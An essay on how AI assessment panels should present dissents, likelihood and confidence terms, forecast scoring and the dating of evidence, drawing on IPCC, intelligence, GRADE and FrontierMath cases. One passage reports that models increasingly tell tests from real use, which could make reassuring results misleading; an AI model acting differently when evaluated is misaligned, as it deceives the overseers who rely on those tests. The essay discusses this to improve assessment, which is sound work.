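The best argument for leaving dissents out is that readers overreact to them. In 2016 Derek Koehler reported several experiments on "false balance", the practice of giving two sides similar prominence when most experts are on one of them. Participants saw how many members of an expert panel took each side on various issues, and some also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Those who read the comments were worse at telling which issues had a strong consensus, and less likely to think that the experts agreed enough on the high-consensus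 issues to guide government policy.

Those participants had the complete count in front of them, and a finding followed by a minority statement and a count looks a lot like Koehler's experiment. His results suggest that it isn't enough for readers to see that a dissent comes from three members out of forty, which is the usual defence of printing one.

Research showing that the public copes well with uncertainty does not extend to disagreement among experts. In a 2020 review of experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that telling people about error ranges and similar technical limits usually did no harm and sometimes had positive effects. Telling them that experts disagreed tended to have negative effects, such as lower trust or belief. People may take disagreement as a sign that nobody knows the answer, whereas a margin of error can suggest that scientists have been careful.

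Industries have exploited this reaction for decades. In January 1954 American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers, saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for more research. They kept funding scientists and publicising doubts long after the evidence was overwhelming. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) shows that a few of the same scientists later cast doubt on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

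In 1998 opponents of the Kyoto climate treaty sent American scientists a petition with an article laid out to resemble one from the National Academy of Sciences' own journal. A former president of the Academy wrote the covering letter, and the Academy had to announce that it was not involved. In an experiment published in 2017, Sander van der Linden and colleagues found that telling people that 97% of climate scientists agreed on human-caused warming raised their estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. When people also saw the petition, almost all of that gain disappeared.

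The admission conditions would exclude that petition, because most of its signatories had no relevant published work and offered no evidence of their own. The conditions would still allow a well-qualified scientist who declared that a tobacco company had paid for his research. An AI company that disliked a finding about its product could probably find a similar author within a week.

A member who threatens to write a dissent may also get the others to soften a sentence that the evidence supports. After publication, people can keep quoting a dissent without the majority's reply, even years after the question has been settled.

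### What it costs to hide a disagreement

A dissent left out of a report stays secret only until someone who knows about it discloses it. According to the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004), the White House released the key judgements of the Iraq estimate in July 2003, after a controversy over claims that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The release, four months after the invasion, let the public read that the State Department's intelligence bureau had called those claims "highly dubious". The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* adds that this dissent was also missing from some later intelligence reports. The agencies lost much of their credibility over Iraq. It is impossible to say how much of that loss came from the missing dissents, because the failure to find weapons would have done great damage anyway.

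British ministers lost trust in a similar way over mad cow disease. In 1989 a committee chaired by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged it "most unlikely" that the disease would affect human health, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance for years and mostly forgot the warning. In March 1996 they had to announce that the disease had probably killed people. The official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake and that the public felt betrayed. The whole committee shared the warning, so the case supports candour in general more than minority statements.

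Experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic had similar results. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found in 2020 that playing down the uncertainty in forecasts could raise short-term support for using them, but that later reversals could weaken this effect or reduce trust in science. In a British trial published in 2022, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues showed people either a confident announcement about a new vaccine or one that was open about uncertainty, then told them the vaccine worked less well than hoped. Trust fell less among those who had read the more open announcement.

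Neither experiment hid a disagreement among experts and then revealed it, which is the test a panel would most like to see. So the evidence that printing a disagreement lowers confidence is more direct than the evidence that hiding one lowers it further once it is revealed. But Koehler's participants mainly went wrong on issues where the experts nearly all agreed. A reader who concludes that a panel split twenty-two to eight is divided has understood it correctly.

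So a panel should print the statements that qualify, but take the most care with lone objections to well-established findings. Those can go in an appendix, with a short pointer in the main text, unless the objector is the only member who knows the subject. When van der Linden and colleagues warned people about the petition in advance and explained what was wrong with its list of signatories, up to two-thirds of the gain survived. Stating the dissenters' field and number before their argument may work in a similar way. A panel could easily test this by showing a draft page to thirty officials and asking them how many members support the finding.

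### Writing the statement

A useful minority statement begins by quoting the contested sentence and giving the finding the dissenters would put in its place, followed by their reasons. The panel then adds the dissenters' names, how many members took each side and how many had no view. The dissenters must also name evidence that would settle the question, which is hard to do if nothing could refute their objection. The majority replies below, and the report's summary refers readers to the statement.

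Three contributors to the 2026 Safety Report have since published a view that can fill this form. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani belonged to its writing group, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. None of them filed a dissent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such bottlenecks as fixed, and want to know whether trials could be made faster.

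Bengio and colleagues write on the "Key developments" page that "AI has been adopted faster than previous technologies like the personal computer". They report that at least 700 million people use the leading systems each week. A minister could easily conclude that AI's economic effects will arrive faster too.

Narayanan and Kapoor had answered that comparison in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They cited a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for the personal computer within three years. Most of these generative AI users used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A personal computer also cost far more than access to a chatbot.

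The statement below is an illustration based on their published work. They did not write it and have not said that they object to the sentence. The majority's reply is also invented.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Contested sentence | "AI has been adopted faster than previous technologies like the personal computer" |
| Alternative finding | AI has gained users faster than the personal computer did. This does not show that it is changing work or institutions faster, because people and organisations take time to adapt. |
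| Reasons | In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Trying a chatbot costs little, while buying a computer was a large expense. |
| Names and interests | Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan. They are founding STABL, a non-profit that will study what slows AI's effects. |
| Numbers on each side | Three for the alternative finding. Nobody has asked the other contributors. |
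| What would settle it | Repeated surveys of the hours people spend using AI at work, with measures of output from the same firms, compared with the personal computer at the same age. |
| Majority's reply | The sentence is about adoption and makes no claim about effects. Weekly use by 700 million people is more than curiosity. We also write that adoption is highly uneven across regions. |
| Pointer in the summary | "AI has gained users faster than the personal computer did. Three contributors caution that its effects may not arrive faster (statement 1)." |

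The two sides nearly agree. If the majority added "by number of users" to its sentence, the three might have nothing left to contest. That is a good reason to fill in the form while the report is still a draft, when the authors can settle a dispute by changing a few words, as judges do when they circulate draft opinions.

The line about numbers is the weakest, and only an elicitation could improve it. The figures on working hours are more than two years old, so anyone filing this statement today would need newer ones. If people now use AI for a much larger share of their working day, the main reason for the statement would be weaker.

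The form also leaves out much of the essay. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. These results concern what AI can do, so they would belong in a separate statement attached to a finding about capabilities. If the authors put both objections on one page, a reader persuaded by one might wrongly take the other as proved.

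## Saying how likely a finding is and how good the evidence is

Minority statements and counts show how many authors accept a finding, but not how sure they are. Of the twenty-two who accept the finding about software repairs, some may think it almost certain and others only a little more likely than not. All twenty-two may also be relying on the same fifty repairs. A report therefore needs to state separately how probable a finding is and how good the evidence for it is.

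### Two coins

A sensible person might give a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss both to an ordinary coin that has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses and to a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. The estimate for the ordinary coin is based on those tosses, whereas the estimate for the bent coin only reflects the lack of any reason to favour one side.

The difference matters when new evidence arrives. A simple formula that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of heads, after *h* heads in *n* tosses, as

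(*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Suppose we toss each coin ten more times and both land heads eight times. The estimate for the bent coin rises from 50% to 9/12, or 75%. The estimate for the ordinary coin becomes 5,009/10,012, which still rounds to 50.0%.

A few test tosses are worth paying for before betting on the bent coin, but not before betting on the ordinary one. A ministry can likewise use confidence to decide whether to gather more evidence before it acts. If its advisers think AI agents will probably work with its old tax software, but have low confidence in that judgement, it should run a trial before changing its hiring plans.

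A finding can be likely even when confidence in it is low, because confidence describes how good the evidence is. In January 2025 the CIA said it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. The agency was putting the likelihood above 50% and describing the evidence as weak. A hurried reader could conclude that it had blamed a laboratory, or that it doubted the idea.

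### The IPCC's grid and its likelihood words

Climate scientists have for years used separate scales for how likely a finding is and how good the evidence is. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask authors first to judge the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and rate it as limited, medium or robust. Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good evidence are consistent. Authors then rate the agreement as low, medium or high, and what they may report depends on the combination of the two ratings.

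| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two grid terms | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two grid terms | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two grid terms |
| Low agreement | The two grid terms only | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two grid terms |

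Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and generally rises towards the top right of the grid. No formula converts a cell into a confidence level, so two teams can rate the same combination of evidence and agreement differently. There is no specific rule for the middle cell, where many findings about AI would probably fall. The finding on software repairs, supported by twenty-two of thirty authors and one company's test, would probably count as medium agreement and limited evidence. It would be best to report only those two terms, without a confidence level.

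Mastrandrea and colleagues also want the chapter to include a "traceable account" of how its authors weighed the evidence behind each key finding. Authors should report findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and should explain why they are reporting them. If one finding depends on another, authors should judge the two separately. For example, a group might have medium confidence that AI progress would speed up if AI systems did most AI research, but low confidence that they will do most of it by 2030.

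IPCC authors express likelihood with seven terms that have fixed probabilities, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They can base a probability on statistics, models or expert elicitation. They may leave out the confidence level when it is high or very high, so "very likely" with no confidence level implies strong evidence, but only readers who know the rule would realise this.

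### The intelligence agencies' words

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, adopted its current standards for analysts, *ICD 203*, in 2015 to replace a 2007 version. Under *ICD 203*, analysts should explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They express likelihood with one of two sets of seven terms, which the table shows beside the IPCC's.

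| IPCC term | Probability | *ICD 203* terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely / probable | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% |
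| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% |

A climate scientist would call an event with an 85% probability "likely", while an intelligence analyst would call it "very likely". At 40%, the scientist would say "about as likely as not" and the analyst "unlikely". The IPCC's bands are also nested, so its "likely" includes near-certainties, while the analyst's "likely" stops at 80%. An AI panel could easily have members from both traditions, who would agree on the wording of a finding but understand it to mean different probabilities.

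*ICD 203* requires analysts who mix the two sets of terms to add a disclaimer, so that readers don't look for a difference between "likely" and "probable". It also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, reports that questions from senior readers had shown confusion about sentences that contained both. The CIA's statement on COVID-19 contains both in one sentence.

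Confidence levels can also hide differences in how they are set. NIU found that the criteria all put most weight on the quality of the sources, but that some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the potential for deception. AI assessments should consider deception too, because Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A reassuring result deserves less confidence if the model may have recognised the test.

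### GRADE's reasons for doubt

Medicine has a better system for explaining why evidence is weak, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Organisations such as the World Health Organization and Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews, use it. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome, so the evidence on one treatment can be high certainty for pain relief and low certainty for survival.

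| Certainty | What the reviewers think |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate. |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but could be substantially different. |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different from the estimate. |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate. |

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then take off one or two levels for any of five reasons:

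- Risk of bias: researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the studies cover different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
- Imprecision: there are too few data to pin the effect down.
- Publication bias: researchers have probably left unwelcome results unpublished.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

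We can try this on whether AI tools make programmers faster. Bengio and colleagues write that many studies have found benefits from using AI, but that in one recent study it slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it was helping. If the evidence came from randomised trials, its certainty rating would start at high. It would drop a level for inconsistency, unless the programmers' experience explained the difference, and another for indirectness, because the tools in the studies are older than the ones people use now. That would leave a rating of low, and the two reasons for lowering it point to what a better study would look like.

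Evidence is indirect when it measures something other than what the finding claims. This is a bigger problem for AI than for most of medicine, because an AI system can change between testing and use, while aspirin stays the same between the trial and the prescription. Checking for indirectness also catches errors in summaries. The executive summary from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI credits self-driving chemistry labs with more than a tenfold increase in "the speed of materials discovery", but in the chapters the tenfold increase is in data throughput. A lab that produces ten times as much data may not discover useful materials ten times as fast.

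GRADE suits questions about the effects of an intervention, and it has no obvious starting level for a benchmark score or a scenario for 2030. An AI panel could still use GRADE's five reasons for lowering confidence without its starting levels, and give at least one reason for each finding rated below high confidence.

### How people read probability words

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, though all had approved the sentence.

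Fixed definitions of probability words help less than one might hope. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por published an experiment in which 223 volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probabilities the authors meant. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported a version with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Some participants could look at the IPCC's table of definitions, while others saw the numerical range next to each probability word.

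People who had only the words and the table gave answers too close to 50%, taking "very likely" to mean less likely than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" to mean more likely. When the sentence included the range, answers were closer to the definitions and people distinguished the terms better. The pattern was similar across languages.

In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues measured this effect for the *ICD 203* words in 924 people, divided into four groups. In the group without definitions, 32% of answers on average matched the official meaning. Putting the range in brackets after the word raised this to 66%. Neither a link to the full table nor a note that appeared when the reader pointed at the word helped substantially. A panel that defines "likely" only in its glossary should therefore expect most readers to miss the definition, and even with the numbers in the sentence, about a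 third of answers will be wrong.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may also interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. "Unlikely" could then suggest a different probability for a software failure than for a catastrophe, which is another reason to print the range.

Numerical ranges did little to reduce people's trust in five experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, although some authors worry that ranges will make people trust a report less. The experiments had 5,780 participants in total, and one ran on the BBC News website. Participants saw figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but any loss of trust was small and came mostly from verbal statements, such as a warning that the true number could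 be higher or lower.

The statistics were mostly well established, with modest margins of error. The result may not hold for a panel that puts the chance of a catastrophe between 1% and 30%. It also does not cover open disagreement among experts, which tends to lower trust more.

### Authors who use the same scale differently

Authors can misread the scales as well. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* examines three IPCC special reports written after the Fifth Assessment Report, which critics had accused of applying the scales inconsistently. The IPCC had not revised its framework since 2010, and the distinctions between its scales remained unclear. Authors' growing use of confidence terms continued in the special reports.

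Kause (2022) led a survey of IPCC authors from different disciplines. Physical scientists knew the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty better than the others and followed it more often. When authors rated confidence, the evidence influenced them more than the degree of agreement did. They also let confidence ratings affect how they read likelihood words, giving a wider range of probabilities for the same word when it appeared with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence".

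O'Reilly observes in *Uncertainty* that the IPCC's leaders intend the standard terms to make reports clearer, but that the resulting stylised sentences are harder to read. This is a good reason to use the terms only for key findings.

The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance for its sixth assessment. Anyone borrowing the scales should check what the seventh is using, since the IPCC held an expert review of the first draft of its physical science volume from 10 August to 2 October 2026. An AI panel could also test its own scale with little effort before drafting, by asking every chapter's authors to rate the same ten findings. If one chapter's authors rate a finding "medium" and another's rate it "low", the panel can fix the definitions before publication.

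### "Likely", "plausible" and "could" in the AI reports

The glossary of the 2026 Safety Report has no entry for "likely", "plausible" or "confidence". Bengio and colleagues often use "likely", as when they write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". The word means a probability of at least 66% on the IPCC's scale, and between 55% and 80% on the intelligence scale. They describe all their scenarios of progress to 2030 as "plausible", which implies no minimum probability.

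They come closest to a proper scale in a table on cyberattacks. They rate AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, because it clearly has the necessary capabilities and several sources report real use by multiple actors. For influence operations, they write "likely" and cite only the reports of real use. For stolen data and passwords, they judge AI's contribution limited and probably secondary to other factors. Readers can see why the ratings differ. With a percentage range after each term, the table would be a model for the rest of the report.

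Sections of the Safety Report also have a heading for evidence gaps, and the text under it often explains in which direction the evidence could mislead. In the section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues point out that benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, but can also understate it if the testers fail to draw out what the model can do. This is close to one of GRADE's reasons for downgrading evidence. But without a common scale, a minister can't compare the gap in one section with the gap in another. The report also warns that including a risk in the chapter doesn't imply that it is likely or severe, so readers have to work out the likelihood themselves.

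In its July 2026 report, the UN panel uses no scale for likelihood or confidence. Near the end, it lists its main evidence gaps, seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". One is the malicious use of biology and chemistry, where the actual extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". In the executive summary, nearly forty pages earlier, the panel writes only that advanced AI "may allow" novices to do harm in fields including biotechnology.

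The panel's "may" is hard to interpret even when the subject is harmless. In its summary, the panel writes that AI "may have reduced" the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% in some settings. In a later chapter, it writes that AI "can cut" the same work by the same amount. The second version sounds firmer, but readers can't tell whether the panel intended a difference. "May", "can", "could" and "plausible" are compatible with any probability above zero. A panel could ban these words from key findings unless it follows them with a range or says plainly that it has no estimate.

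### "Could not rule out"

In the Safety Report's list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after testing "could not rule out the possibility" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That phrase has probably influenced policy more than any other of its kind in the report.

The phrase covers three different situations, described in a later chapter. As a precaution, OpenAI treated two models as highly capable without definitive evidence that they were. Anthropic had no definitive evidence that its model had crossed the company's threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would find some. A Google DeepMind model had set off an early warning alert. An alert is a sign of danger, while a lack of definitive evidence may only mean that the tests were limited.

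A little arithmetic shows how many probabilities the phrase fits. Suppose a test detects a dangerous capability 70% of the time when a model has it, and never gives a false alarm. The test finds nothing. Someone who thought beforehand that the model had the capability with probability *p* should now think so with probability

0.3*p* / (0.3*p* + 1 − *p*).

| Probability before the test | Probability after it finds nothing |
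|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 11% |
| 70% | 41% |

All three people could truthfully write that the test could not rule out the capability, because only a test that never missed anything could rule it out. A company with a poor test could use the phrase about a harmless model, and a company with a frightening result could use it to sound calm.

The words can be informative if they come with an estimate. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues write that AI developers need about three times less computing power each year for the same performance, and that studies can't rule out rates anywhere from two to six times.

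Such numbers are hard to produce for biological weapons. National laws and treaties restrict the tests, so researchers often use harmless substitute tasks, and developers withhold some results that could be dangerous to publish. Bengio and colleagues cite one recent study in which AI without safeguards gave substantial help on substitute tasks beyond what internet access alone provided. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and tested models that are now outdated. Experts also disagree about how much protection still comes from the difficulty of getting equipment and materials and carrying out complex procedures.

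These points answer two questions that "could not rule out" runs together: whether AI gives a novice useful knowledge, and whether that knowledge would lead to a weapon. A panel could separate them:

> It is likely (55–80%) that the most capable AI models of 2025, without safeguards, would give a novice substantially more useful knowledge than internet searches alone would. We have low confidence in this judgement because one study found a substantial effect but earlier, smaller studies found little or none, and all of these studies used harmless substitute tasks. We give no probability that this help would lead to a weapon, because there is too little evidence on how far practical obstacles would stop a novice.

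The range is invented for illustration, and a real panel would elicit it from experts. The companies would still have had reason to add safeguards, since a precaution can make sense at a 10% probability if the harm is large enough. But a health ministry could now see that it needs better studies of the practical obstacles, which the original sentence doesn't mention.

Intelligence agencies allow analysts to give a likelihood with low confidence, as long as each has its own sentence. This fits AI better than the IPCC approach, in which Mastrandrea and colleagues expect confidence to be high before authors give the likelihood of an event. The IPCC approach suits a field with long records and tested models. In AI, it would remove the probability from nearly every finding that worries governments, and ministers would then make their own estimates.

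### Checking whether the numbers were right

If a panel publishes probabilities, others can check its judgement. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A single forecast can't show this, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

The usual measure of accuracy for a single forecast is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If *p* is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

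(*p* − outcome)².

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The median forecast of a sudden acceleration in AI progress was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Those forecasts would score as follows.

| Forecast | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| 8% | (0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85 | (0.08 − 0)² ≈ 0.006 |

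Both groups score badly if the acceleration happens, the superforecasters more so, but the superforecasters score slightly better if it doesn't. Over many such questions, the 20% forecasts would score better than the 8% forecasts only if more than 14% of the events happened. Ten questions wouldn't be enough to show which forecasts were better, because even if 20% were right every time, there would be an 11% chance that none of ten independent events happened.

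The score also rewards honesty. If an event's real chance is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* can expect an average score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term comes from luck, which the forecaster can't change. The first term is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so nobody gains by exaggerating a risk to get attention or playing it down to seem calm.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which events are more likely. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. Someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A second forecaster says 60% for 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 happen. She is equally well calibrated but scores 0.15, because she distinguishes the more likely events from the less likely ones.

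This kind of checking also works outside weather forecasting. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious. When they called an event likely, it happened more often than they had forecast. In each edition, an AI panel could give a dozen of its probabilities a date and a method for checking them, then publish the scores in a later edition.

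### False precision and when to leave the number out

Many scientists dislike putting a number on a judgement because the number looks more exact than the judgement is. The objection has a long history. According to a CIA account, the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting in January 1976 with percentages in two of its main series of reports, when senior officials were unhappy with intelligence in general. Nearly forty years later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was still looking for better ways to convey uncertainty.

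The objection is right about figures such as 12.8%, which comes from one formula for combining the 20% and the 8%, because eighteen forecasters can't justify the decimal. But readers who see "likely" still have to choose a number for themselves, and the experiments show that they choose different ones. A range such as 55–80% gives them all the same numbers and makes the imprecision clear.

Rounding too much also loses information. In a 2018 study, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to match common verbal categories, including those that intelligence analysts use, and the forecasts became less accurate. The forecasts came from tournaments with questions that could soon be checked, so the study doesn't show that anyone can tell 8% from 12% for an event in 2050.

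Readers may still quote only the middle of a range. A panel can reduce this risk by rounding to the nearest 5% or 10%, except near 0 and 100%, and by stating the confidence level in the sentence after the range.

Some findings should be reported without a probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues set out six steps for matching the form of a statement to how much its authors know. The table applies these steps to examples from the two AI reports.

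| What the authors know | What they should give | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous or the causes are poorly understood | Evidence and agreement only, and the factors that matter | How individual use of AI adds up to changes in social cohesion |
| The direction, but not the size | Confidence, if possible | AI's contribution to the speed and scale of cyberattacks |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible | The amount of high-quality text on the public internet |
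| A range | A probability for the range, if possible | Yearly gains in the efficiency of AI training |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood | Six years of AI progress in two |
| A full set of probabilities | The spread, including the extremes | Economists' forecasts of American productivity growth |

A panel should also leave the number out if its members' plausible ranges together cover nearly the whole scale, and explain what the members would need to know to narrow those ranges. When the answer depends mostly on what the reader decides, a conditional probability is more useful. A minister who asks how likely AI is to fail in the tax office needs one figure for a system with human checks and another for a system without them.

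Authors who have no idea how likely a finding is should say so rather than call it "about as likely as not". On the IPCC's scale, that phrase means a probability between 33% and 66%, and someone who has no idea can't rule out 5%. If the evidence is overwhelming, authors can state the finding as a fact, without qualifiers. For example, the claim that AI systems can write computer code doesn't need a confidence level.

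## Dating each finding and estimating how long it will hold

A finding's likelihood and confidence level reflect what the authors thought when they stopped reviewing evidence. Someone who opens the report eight months later also needs to know when that was and whether that kind of finding tends to last.

### Four dates

Every finding about what an AI system can do has a test date, when somebody ran the system, and an evidence cut-off, after which the authors considered nothing new. It also has a publication date, and it should have an expiry date, after which nobody should rely on it without rechecking it. Most reports print only the publication date prominently, although it is the least useful for judging how old the evidence is.

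Bengio and colleagues write that the most capable systems succeed half the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on much simpler tasks lasting 25 minutes. These figures match the results METR published for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. The report came out on 3 February 2026, 65 days after its evidence cut-off at the end of November but about 180 days after the test. If task horizons double every seven months, they grow by 24% in 65 days and by 80% in 180. If they double every four months, they nearly triple in 180 days. A reader who knows only the cut-off date will therefore adjust the figures upward by too little.

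The evidence keeps aging after publication. If the next edition also appears in early February, officials will by then be using evidence at least fourteen months old, long enough for a horizon that doubles every seven months to quadruple.

The July 2026 report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can't literally reflect the best evidence available "at the time of publication", as the panel says it does, because forty people had to agree on the text. The report's main chart of test scores has one heading that ends in May 2026 and another that ends in April, so the newest scores were probably one to two months old when the report came out on 1 July. That is a short delay, but the panel's first comprehensive report isn't due until 2027, and governments may be using the July scores until then.

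### What Bengio did about o3

One way to handle evidence that arrives too late is to add a note at the front of the report, as Bengio did for OpenAI's o3 model in the January 2025 Safety Report. OpenAI announced o3's results on 20 December 2024, fifteen days after writing had ended, and the report came out on 29 January.

The note is more useful than a general warning that AI moves quickly, because readers could tell from it which chapters to distrust and in which direction they were likely to be wrong. Bengio explained that o3 did better partly because it used more computing power on each problem, and named the risks this could affect, including cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control and effects on jobs. He also wrote that there was no public information yet about how o3 performed on open-ended real-world work.

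Because of the note's position, an official who received only the chapter on cyberattacks would not have seen it. Lines beside the affected findings would have solved this, and there was probably time to add them in the few weeks left before publication.

Late results also need a description of the test behind them. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics run by the research group Epoch AI. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have given the model better tools or more computing power, or used a different set of problems (180 rather than Epoch AI's 290). Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, noticed a similar discrepancy with the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI had published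 one score of at most 10% and another of at least 25%, and Epoch AI's test gave 11%.

### Checking that two scores come from the same test

In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues also cite a forecast for FrontierMath, in which experts gave a 50% chance of AI reaching 55% accuracy by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel has 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), collected the forecasts in 2025. Five months after the Safety Report appeared, the UN panel put the leading score at 88%.

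The 2030 forecast and the AI score that appears to have passed it four years early almost certainly come from different versions of the problem set. The experts made their forecasts about the original version. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a corrected version. According to the final count in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total.

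On the old version, progress looked much slower. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50%, and in April OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro, still below the 55% forecast.

We can estimate how much of the jump from 52.4% to 88% came from the corrections. GPT-5.5 Pro solved about 152 of the 290 private problems in the first three tiers, the set that the UN panel used for its chart. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, which suggests that about 166 of the 290 were sound. If the model lost the point on every faulty problem, it solved

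152 / 166 ≈ 92%

of the sound ones. If only a third of the problems were faulty, the figure is 152 / 193, or 79%. The 88% lies between the two, so the corrections could account for nearly all of the jump. It also means that the forecast of 75% by 2030 may have been impossible to reach on the old problems. A perfect mathematician would have scored around two-thirds, unless she happened to repeat the mistakes in the answer key.

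The experts were still too cautious about AI. Tier 4 of FrontierMath has research-level problems that are harder than any in the forecast, and the best score on the corrected Tier 4 is now 100%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. But an assessment that compared 75% with 88% without mentioning the new problems would misrepresent the evidence, even though it would be right that the experts were too cautious.

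There are smaller mismatches too. Bengio and colleagues call the problems "undergraduate-level", while Epoch AI says the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text for reasoning, because they kept reaching the limit. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has all 290 of the old private problems and the solutions to 237. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

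Forecasts can also be too high. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fifteen forecasters gave a median of 66% for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). The record of 50% was not set until 2026, so the best score on the old problems at the end of 2025 was lower. Correcting the problems would have brought that score closer to the forecast.

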